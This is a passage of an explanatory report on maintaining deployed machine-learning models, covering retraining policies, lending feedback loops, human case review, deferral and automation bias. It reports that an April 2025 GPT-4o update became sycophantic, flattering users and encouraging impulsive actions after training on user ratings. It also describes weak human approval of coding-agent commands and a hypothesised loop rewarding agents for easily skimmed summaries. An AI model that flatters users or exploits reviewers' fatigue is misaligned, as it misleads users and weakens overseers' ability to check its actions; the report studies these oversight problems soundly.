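*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) bases the cost of staleness on the errors a model is expected to make on the queries it receives, so this cost can rise when the queries change even if the training data do not.

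*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) shows how uncertain such estimates can be. It derives the best interval for re-testing an AI agent but gives no figure, because the researchers did not know what testing and errors cost the firm. They did estimate how quickly an old test result loses its value. After about five weeks, the uncertainty about the agent's quality was as large as the biggest change they had seen after a software release. The five-week estimate had a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks.

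The formula assumes that a model's performance declines steadily and that retraining fully restores it. If a gang starts testing stolen cards at petrol stations, the bank's losses may jump within a day, and a 32-day schedule could leave the old model in place for another month. The bank could instead retrain when an alarm indicates a change.

### Schedules compared with alarms

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a model classified a long stream of cases and received the correct answer right after each prediction. Halfway through, the relationship between the features and the answers changed. The model could be retrained at most 5, 10 or 20 times, depending on the run. Each retraining lasted for 3 to 2,050 cases, during which the old version stayed in use and no other retraining could start.

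There were three policies, plus a control that never retrained:

- A fixed schedule spread the budget evenly over the stream.
- An error alarm triggered retraining when the recent error rate passed a limit.
- A drift detector called ADWIN compared older and newer stretches of the error record and triggered retraining when they differed by more than chance would explain.

The change was abrupt in some runs, gradual in others, and recurring in a third group, where the old and new patterns alternated. Dasari used artificial data and real records of network traffic and loans from LendingClub. The table gives accuracy on the artificial data after the change, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

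| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | **70.3%** | **71.2%** | 56.0% |
| Error alarm | 61.8% | 61.4% | **60.1%** |
| Drift detector | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule outperformed the other methods by 9 to 16 percentage points under abrupt and gradual drift. It trailed the error alarm by four points under recurring drift, where the pattern switched every 1,000 cases and the schedule matched the switches only by chance. This is weak evidence against the schedule, because the gap was not statistically significant after Dasari corrected for the number of comparisons. On the real data, the schedule had the highest average accuracy for both network traffic (84%, against 76% for the error alarm and 71% for the detector) and loans (70%, against 67% and 69%).

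The error alarm failed mostly by acting too early, using 66% to 77% of its budget before the change. With short delays, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the change and never afterwards. Longer delays raised its accuracy under abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because each unfinished retraining blocked the next unnecessary one. The drift detector retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its budget, because a gradual decline rarely produced a contrast sharp enough to trigger it.

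Delays can also disrupt a retraining schedule. With a budget of 20 retrainings, the schedule called for one every 500 cases, but in one setting each took 520 cases to complete. Every second retraining was therefore skipped, so the model was unintentionally retrained half as often as planned.

Two features of the experiment favoured the schedule. The change always came at the midpoint, when a schedule still had about half its budget left. The error alarm was also very sensitive. On the artificial data, its limit was 27% errors over the last 200 cases, against a normal rate of 23.8%. In a sample of 200, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 3 points, so the alarm would often have gone off when nothing had changed. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these alarms than against alarms in general.

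#### When the model keeps learning

Dasari repeated the comparison with models that also made a small adjustment after every case. With these models, the choice of policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. Nine differences were statistically significant, but all were below 1.5 percentage points. On the artificial data, every policy, including never retraining, reached about 77% because the small adjustments had already brought the model up to date.

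Dasari concludes that teams should update models continuously if they can, and otherwise retrain on a schedule. Continuous updating is hard to apply at a bank. The simulated models received the correct answer immediately, while a bank may wait weeks for a customer to dispute a payment. The models were also all linear (they added up weighted features), and large neural networks may respond differently to small updates. Continuous updating also leaves no natural point to test a new version before customers encounter it.

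#### Drift that did no consistent harm

Dasari rejected one dataset that is as informative as those in the main experiment. It contained 590,000 transactions with 428 features each, and 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 features shifted by a statistically significant amount, yet the model did not consistently get worse. In 51 of 54 trial settings, the drift detector used its whole budget on false alarms before the test was meant to begin.

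A bank that retrained whenever its inputs changed would have made many unnecessary updates. Dasari left the dataset out of the main results because if a model stays accurate, there is no way to compare how well different policies repair it. The main results therefore cover only situations in which retraining was worthwhile, and a team with a live model doesn't know in advance whether its own situation is one of them.

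### Forecasting whether an update will pay

Regol and colleagues designed a method that compares the benefit of retraining with its cost, whereas a drift alarm only detects a change. The method tests each of a small set of past models on data from later periods and fits a simple statistical model to the results. The statistical model predicts how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be in future periods. The method then compares the total cost of retraining now with the cost of waiting. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it uses a cautious estimate for each option, which the true cost should exceed only 5% of the time.

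Someone still has to specify how much retraining costs relative to errors. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a plain-language account of the method by the payment service Cash App, describes this as deciding how many dollars a percentage point of accuracy is worth. Regol and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be very difficult to estimate, but they found that moderate mistakes in the estimate did little harm, much as with the square-root formula.

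On electricity-price data, the forecasting method retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost of retraining was low and 0.1 times when it was high. With perfect knowledge of the future, the best numbers would have been 5.6 and 0. A version of ADWIN retrained about once in both cases because it doesn't take the cost of retraining into account. Across a range of retraining costs, the forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. Its advantage was about 18% on wildlife photographs but negligible on online reviews.

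The same experiments give reason to doubt that schedules are generally better. A fixed interval tuned on past data cost more than the ADWIN version on six of the seven datasets, although some gaps were small. False alarms in these experiments cost money but did not use up a limited budget, which may explain why alarms did better than in Dasari's simulations.

#### Alerting a person or going back

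Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a system that can respond to drift by retraining, alerting a person while the current model stays in place, or rolling back to the previous version. The system retrains only if a detector reports a change, at least 70% of the labels it needs have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If it detects a change but either of the other conditions is not met, it sends an alert. A new version first handles one case in five, then all of them, while the old one stays available. The system rolls back if the new version performs clearly worse or the incoming data look faulty.

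The main reason for this caution is that the data may be faulty. If a terminal sends amounts in pence instead of pounds, the resulting errors may look like drift, and a model retrained on those payments will learn the fault.

The researchers expected their system to do at least about as well as simpler policies everywhere, but it did not. They tested it on 13 datasets, first assuming that one retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction. On every dataset, either retraining at regular intervals or retraining at every alarm had the best average result or tied for it. When retraining cost more, the new system beat both of those policies, and a policy of never retraining, on four datasets, but only within certain cost ranges. On one dataset, for example, a retraining had to cost as much as 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions. The example bank could not easily tell whether it was inside such a range,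 because the study treated all errors as equally bad, while the bank's update costs as much as 25 missed frauds or 500 false alarms.

At the lowest of those prices, removing the trial stage, and with it the ability to roll back, improved results on 11 of the 13 datasets. The trial had screened out many new versions that would have helped. In a test designed for rollback, the researchers added subtle faults to the data. The system rolled back at least once after the faults began in 22 of 30 runs, but it still did worse than the policies that simply kept retraining.

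These findings weaken the case for trial releases where updates are cheap and errors are minor. They provide little evidence about releases that could do serious harm, because the simulations counted only wrong predictions as the harm from a bad version. Sadeghian and colleagues also warn that an automatic rollback in credit or health care can restore a model that was replaced because of its known faults.

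### Which data to use

Including older data in training gives a model more examples, but they may not reflect current conditions. The right balance varies widely. When Sadeghian and colleagues lengthened the training window from 2,700 cases to 4,000, results improved on one group of datasets but became much worse on two datasets of insect sensor readings, where the longer window covered more of the changes in the data.

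More data will not help if the system's own decisions determine which outcomes the organisation sees. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this feedback loop in hiring, lending and policing. An employer learns about the skills of only the people it hired, and police record crime only in the neighbourhoods they patrol. The loop does not arise when the organisation sees every outcome regardless of the model's output. An airline, for example, finds out whether each flight was late, including those its model predicted would be on time.

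#### A lender that cannot see its mistakes

Suppose a lender earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 1,000 on each default. It should lend to anyone whose risk of default is below 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. Its model estimates a 12% risk for self-employed applicants, based on a few old loans, but the true figure is now 6%. The lender rejects them all, so it never sees how many would have repaid. Next year's training data will contain no recent loans to self-employed people, and the model can repeat its mistake indefinitely.

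*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as its design allows. In a lending version of the paper's example, every applicant would repay, but only 10% have a long credit history. The model is so simple that it can raise the scores of applicants with a long history only by lowering everyone else's. The lender first accepts only those with a long history, and they all repay. Because the new training data link a long history with repayment and include no one else, retraining pushes the two groups' scores as far apart as possible. The new model fits all the available data perfectly but is wrong about the 90% of applicants without a long history.

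The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants whom the model would reject. Suppose the lender in the first example approves 200 self-employed applicants at random. If their true risk is 6%, about 12 will default and the lender will earn 6,800. If it is 12%, as the model estimated, about 24 will default and the lender will lose 6,400. Either way, the lender learns which estimate is probably correct. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) finds that without such exploration a lender can keep its threshold too high and approve too few people from minority groups. It proposes controlling the cost by limiting how far below the threshold the lender goes and how often. People still have to set those limits, and some of the borrowers who default may be worse off than if they had been rejected.

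A cheaper approach is to infer what rejected applicants would have done. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested this with data from an online lender that had approved some loans at random, so they could check their methods against the full range of applicants. Adding inferred outcomes to the training data helped only modestly. Correcting how they tested the model helped more. A lender that tests a model only on accepted applicants will overestimate its accuracy, because the hardest cases are missing. To correct for this, the researchers used prior knowledge to fill in plausible outcomes for rejected applicants repeatedly, then averaged the model's performance over all the repetitions. Using this test to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

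Staff can make the problem harder to correct by rejecting applicants for reasons that are not among the model's features. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a court judgment. Those applicants look acceptable in the data, so a statistical correction based on the recorded features cannot account for why they are missing.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious form of training. For each rejected applicant, someone specifies a range for the probability of repayment, and the method trains the model for the worst case within that range. This guarantees that the model stays within a calculable distance of the one the lender would get if it knew every outcome. In simulated lending, the method came close to that ideal. The guarantee is less useful when the range is wide. With a range of 0% to 100%, it still holds but may allow a very large error.

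### Whether to release: OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

A new version of a model can pass every formal test and still be a mistake to release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

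The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In one, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which software scores the model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring ones. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

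Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- Tests on prepared questions generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt "slightly off". Some were more concerned about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy.
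- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The A/B test was not fully independent of training, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model will then score better on a test that uses those ratings.

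OpenAI then had to choose between the favourable figures and the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The company writes "we decided" without naming a person or role, so outsiders can't tell who made the final choice or whether the testers had the power to stop the release.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. To reduce the harm quickly, staff changed the system prompt late that night. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people only if staff had looked for the right problem, because the small A/B test had failed to reveal it.

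In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it said that problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts could now block a release, even if the only evidence was people's judgement and the metrics looked good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes offer early versions to volunteers, and announce even subtle updates.

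OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake within a week, and gave no figures for the size of the A/B test or the number of testers who had doubts. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. A company could find out by recording each tester's verdict before every release and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

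## Case review: what a person who checks individual outputs adds

Maintenance decisions affect many cases at once. Many organisations also ask people to check individual outputs, and often present these checks as the main protection against a model's mistakes. The protection they give depends on which outputs people see and whether people decide those cases better than the model would.

### Which outputs people see

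Organisations mostly use one of four designs, or a mixture of them.

| Design | What a person checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of everything | Every output, before it takes effect | The work grows with the number of cases |
| Review of uncertain cases | Outputs the model is unsure about | Confident mistakes go through |
| Review on appeal | Outputs that somebody contests | Nobody contests an error they don't notice |
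| Random audit | A random sample, usually afterwards | Only the sampled cases get corrected |

When people review everything, the model makes suggestions and an expert decides each case. Andersen and Maalej recommend this for difficult decisions with serious consequences, such as diagnosis, but warn that it works poorly for large workloads and that experts may blindly trust false evidence. Reviewing only uncertain cases saves labour, but they note that near-perfect accuracy still requires a lot of manual work.

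Appeals, like customers' complaints, mostly reveal false positives, because the author of a hateful post that the model missed has no reason to appeal. An appeal also counts as human review only if a person reads it, and in the Al-Shifa case Meta's software rejected the user's appeal. Random audits correct few mistakes, but reviewers can use them to estimate how many the other designs miss.

### When to hand a case to a person

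Deferral is a rule by which the system passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them. Handing over a case makes sense when

(person's chance of error × cost of an error) + cost of the person's time < model's chance of error × cost of an error

Many systems use a simpler test and defer to a person whenever the model's confidence is low. This test ignores how likely the person is to be right. The person may do no better than the model on a hard case, but may do better even on a fairly easy one if they can get more information by phone.

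Suppose that any wrong decision costs the example bank 100 and an investigator's check costs 5. The bank has 100 payments to new online shops, on which the model is 60% sure and wrong 40% of the time. Investigators have just as little information about these payments and are wrong 38% of the time. The bank also has 100 unusual purchases by long-standing customers, on which the model is 90% sure and wrong 10% of the time. Investigators can phone these customers, so they are wrong only 1% of the time.

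| Policy | Cost for new shops | Cost for long-standing customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Investigators decide everything | 4,300 | 600 | 4,900 |
| Investigators decide where the model is unsure | 4,300 | 1,000 | 5,300 |
| Investigators decide where they reduce the total cost | 4,000 | 600 | **4,600** |

Deferring to investigators when the model's confidence is low is the worst of the four policies. It costs more than no review, because investigators spend their time on payments they can barely judge and never see the ones they could settle with a phone call.

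To apply the full rule, the bank has to know how often its investigators are wrong about each type of payment. It can find out by having them decide a random sample, including payments the model is sure about, and comparing their answers with what later turns out to be true. They should review the sample under ordinary working conditions, since an investigator with ten minutes per case will have a different error rate from one with thirty seconds.

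### Deferral in kidney allocation

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, designed a deferral system for a high-stakes decision in kidney allocation. When an American donor dies, an organisation offers each kidney to compatible patients in an order fixed by national rules. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered never reached a patient, often because the organ deteriorated while offers went down the list. Staff can offer a kidney out of sequence to place it faster, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over.

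The researchers trained models to estimate p, the probability that a patient will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence as twice as harmful as needlessly removing an easy-to-place one. By the threshold formula, a kidney should leave the sequence if its chance of being hard to place is above one-third, or equivalently if p is below 67%.

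Two simple models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules, each give a range for p. A model recommends an action only if its whole range lies on one side of 67%. For one group of otherwise good kidneys with some scarring, the tree's range ran from 49% to 71%, so the tree abstained. The system acts if both models recommend the same action, or if one makes a recommendation and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if they contradict each other.

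In a test set of 21,574 kidneys, this procedure decided 93.5% of cases and deferred the other 6.5%. The researchers sent the deferred cases to XGBoost, a more complex model whose reasoning is harder to inspect, but in practice a person could decide them.

| Recommendations from the two simple models | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the simple models | Accuracy of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agreed | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
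| Only the tree made one | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rule set made one | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither did, or they conflicted (deferred) | 6.5% | No decision | 70.4% |

The kidneys for which only one simple model had made a recommendation were harder to judge than the deferred ones. XGBoost did worse on them, and the simple models did worse than XGBoost. Where only the tree had made a recommendation, deferring to XGBoost would have raised accuracy by nine percentage points, but the system did not defer those cases. Like the bank's confidence test, the system's test measured how uncertain the first decision-maker was but not whether the second would do better.

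No clinician made a decision about any of the deferred kidneys, so the study provides no evidence about what a person would add. "Accuracy" here also means correctly predicting what transplant teams did in the past, and those teams may have turned down kidneys that would have worked well.

Pollack and colleagues looked for such mistakes by having an AI agent compare the 113 rules behind the system's decisions with medical literature that the agent had selected. It proposed keeping 62 rules, sending the cases under 43 to doctors, and considering the opposite action for eight, six of which concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Following all this advice would leave about 19% of kidneys for individual review, three times the original share. Clinicians have yet to verify the advice, but the approach could save them a lot of work, because reading 113 rules as a maintenance task covers more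 than 20,000 kidneys.

### Whether people improve the result

To learn what people add to a model, someone has to compare people using the model with the model alone. This is easy to confuse with comparing how well people do with and without the model, which shows what the model adds.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone in the same experiment, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

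The average combines gains and losses. Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). They did better in tasks such as writing or making images (g = 0.19), although that gain was small enough to be chance.

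An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis discusses, used the same procedure for several tasks and found both patterns.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it when it is right. This matters for case review because in over 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

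The same team repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second result rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Despite these limits, both results are in the same direction as those of the earlier analysis, which included almost none of the same papers.

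In the 2024 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause, though the finding fits the logic of deferral.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* offers a more hopeful reading of the 2024 results. It reanalysed all 74 papers and found that most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had been right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better when participants got this feedback, particularly if the AI's answers were also explained. The pattern is tentative because few of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, but it suggests that a bank should tell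 its investigators how their cases turned out.

None of these averages shows much about rare, very damaging mistakes. A reviewer who reliably stops the worst errors could still be worth having even if they slightly lower overall accuracy.

#### Medical trials

The largest medical trials measure what AI adds to doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which had 105,934 participants. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so the lower workload did not lead to more missed tumours. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the remaining human reading contributed.

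Combining a person with an AI looks less useful in trials that also test the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only the usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model, GPT-4, scored 92% by itself, according to Sánchez.

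A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), gave clinicians the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. *AI Consilium* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that clinicians did better under both arrangements than with the usual resources. However, clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Written cases favour a language model because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts, so the trials are better evidence about reasoning from a case file than about a whole consultation.

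### Automation bias and its opposite

One mistake people can make when reviewing a model's output is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Some police officers made this mistake when they treated facial recognition matches as established identifications.

People leave wrong outputs uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Doctors face similar incentives. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) imagines an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probably cancer. To overrule the tool, the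 doctor must document and justify the decision and reassure the patient, and will have exposed the patient to harm if the tool was right. Accepting the output is easier for the doctor but leads to a biopsy that the patient may not need.

Knowing that a model can be wrong does not reliably stop people from being misled by it. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even physicians who had training in AI. *AI Consilium* summarises another experiment, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

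Other evidence suggests the harm can be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation (2026)* reports a randomised trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after AI advice in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Those percentages include cases in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. If the AI was wrong in 2% of observations, for example, the 0.2% would mean that one in ten of its errors misled a pathologist. An organisation that wants to measure automation bias should therefore calculate the rate using only the cases in which the model was wrong.

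Reviewers can also give a good model too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School on a study of 227 radiologists. The AI ranked chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them, yet it did not improve their performance on average because they discounted its advice. Assistance helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, giving the others to clinicians, and showing them the AI's opinion only when they are uncertain. This would stop doctors from overruling the AI's good answers, but any confident mistakes would reach patients unless someone audited its readings.

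### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in industrial control that develops more slowly than automation bias, which concerns a single decision. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to today's systems. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to supervise the system and step in when it fails. But operators need routine work to stay skilled and keep track of what the system is doing. Better automation gives them less practice, and the failures that remain are the unusual ones that demand the most skill.

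Evidence from colonoscopy fits the argument. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial reviewed by Sánchez, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used software that highlights possible growths, and in 40.4% when they did not. In a separate study, doctors' detection rate without such software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. That study compared two periods without randomising, so another change, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the fall.

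Even if the whole decline is real, patients may still gain overall while the software works. Lost skill matters when the software is unavailable or when a doctor has to notice that it has missed something. Using the software may therefore weaken the skill doctors need to check it.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents give reviewers many more decisions to make. A coding agent may need to read files, install software and run dozens of commands in an hour, and many agents prompt the user for permission along the way. Users who see too many of these requests can develop approval fatigue, the counterpart of alert fatigue, and stop reading the requests.

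Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that supervising agents erodes the abilities supervision requires. They argue from other people's studies and ran no experiment of their own. The most direct evidence they cite comes from software developers, who reported becoming distant from the code they had to review. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on people who used AI to write essays or to help with clinical work, but those people were doing a task with assistance, not overseeing an agent.

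The claim that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one given Bainbridge's argument and the colonoscopy study. A direct test would track how well the same supervisors detect errors over several months and compare them with similar people who work without agents.

The paper then describes a "potential" feedback loop in which tired users approve plans quickly, developers take the approvals as a sign of quality, and training rewards agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which users scrutinise even less. Nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop, but OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update gives some support to one step, since the company suspected that training on users' ratings had contributed to the flattery.

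Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and the person has to keep up. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule out adaptation.

#### How often people approve

Usage data show approval fatigue more clearly than lasting skill loss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

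Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was around 17% early in a session and around 5% after 50 or more requests.

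Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers may take more care with their own projects. The decline within sessions suggests fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even if they were tired, the decline is not evidence that their skills had deteriorated, because tired people can recover overnight.

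### Whether better design can restore useful review

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a Lancet Viewpoint of June 2026 that human review of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as real protection (summarised in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). They say that clinicians lack the time to question outputs, and that oversight built around one supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. AI can also spread existing inequities on a much larger scale than any single doctor could.

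The Viewpoint is an argument and does not measure how often review fails. Experiments on automation bias support its point about individual decisions. Its point about groups follows from how case review works, because a doctor who checks one patient at a time cannot see that a model makes twice as many mistakes for some patients as for others. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one voice in clinical discussions, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and shifting liability from clinicians to institutions.

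Other researchers think review can work if organisations provide the right conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. By this standard, a radiologist who has the authority to reject a finding but only seconds to look at it does not provide meaningful oversight.

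Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a more detailed framework. To monitor a system, people need relevant information, the ability to notice it and the ability to interpret it. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible in the time available. The framework divides oversight into at least three layers, which the researchers illustrate with hospital examples:

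- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases. A system designer notices that the model is drifting and eventually retrains it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining.

Real-time oversight is case review, while systemic oversight consists largely of maintenance decisions. Separating the two addresses part of the Lancet criticism, because people working on systemic oversight can detect unequal error rates that no individual reviewer could see. They also give a reviewer who keeps finding the same mistake someone to report it to.

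Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, applying it showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise shows that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not that filling them reduces harm. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several models or agents interact.

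Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people overseeing agents make fewer, more meaningful decisions, such as reviewing a finished batch of related changes. Anthropic's data are somewhat encouraging, since users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, although many may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach rather than because they spotted a danger.

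Other remedies in the paper address anchoring and lost practice. Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the model's, take regular breaks, and do some of the work unaided. These measures take time, which increases the per-review term in the deferral formula. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

Organisations can also test their reviewers by planting mistakes. Suppose a hospital hides 20 mistakes among a month's AI-written reports, and its reviewers catch 12 of them along with 30 real ones. If the planted mistakes are as easy to spot as the real ones, reviewers catch about 60%, so there were probably about 50 real mistakes, of which reviewers missed about 20. The hospital would have to remove the planted mistakes before they reached a patient. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance,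 which managers could misuse to judge staff performance.

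## Whether the human decisions can themselves be automated

Reviewers who are tired, rushed or less accurate than the model may add little to its decisions. An organisation can reasonably ask whether software should take over their work, and perhaps the maintenance decisions too. One argument that deployed systems will always depend on people has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The world changes after a model goes into use.
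2. Whether a change matters depends on what the system is for and what its errors cost.
3. Those purposes and costs are not in the data.
4. Someone therefore has to supply them for as long as the system runs.

### Testing the argument

The premise that conditions change is usually true, but change does not always make a model worse. In the fraud dataset that Dasari left out of the main results, 190 features shifted and the model did not consistently get worse. Even if nothing changed, the system would still depend on people, because somebody would have to choose a threshold. Change means that somebody has to choose it again, though in a stable field that might happen only every few years.

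The premise about purposes and costs is stronger, and it holds even for a model that predicts as well as possible. Suppose a fraud model makes the best possible use of the information available when a customer pays, and correctly gives one payment a 10% chance of being fraudulent. At the example bank, the threshold was 4.8% if a false alarm cost 10 and 13% if it cost 30, so the bank should stop this payment in the first case and approve it in the second. The right action therefore depends on the cost ratio as well as the prediction.

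As fraud prediction improves, the ratio between the cost of a missed fraud and the cost of a false alarm matters less, because there are fewer errors of either kind. With a perfect predictor, the ratio would not matter at all. People would still have to decide what the system is for, including what counts as fraud, whether to block a card or phone its owner, and which victims to help first when staff are short.

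The premise that purposes and costs are not in the data is true of payment records, which cannot show how much a bank should care about a customer left unable to pay at a till. The premise is doubtful if "the data" also includes records of managers' past choices, because software can learn from those too.

A machine-learning system may need people for two different reasons, their skill and their authority. A bank may need an investigator because she recognises fraud better than software does. That need shrinks as software improves, and it may disappear. The bank may also need its board to decide how much fraud to tolerate, because the board has the authority to do so. More accurate software does not remove that need, just as a program that always predicted a judge's rulings correctly would still not have the power to bind the parties.

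### Language models as annotators and graders

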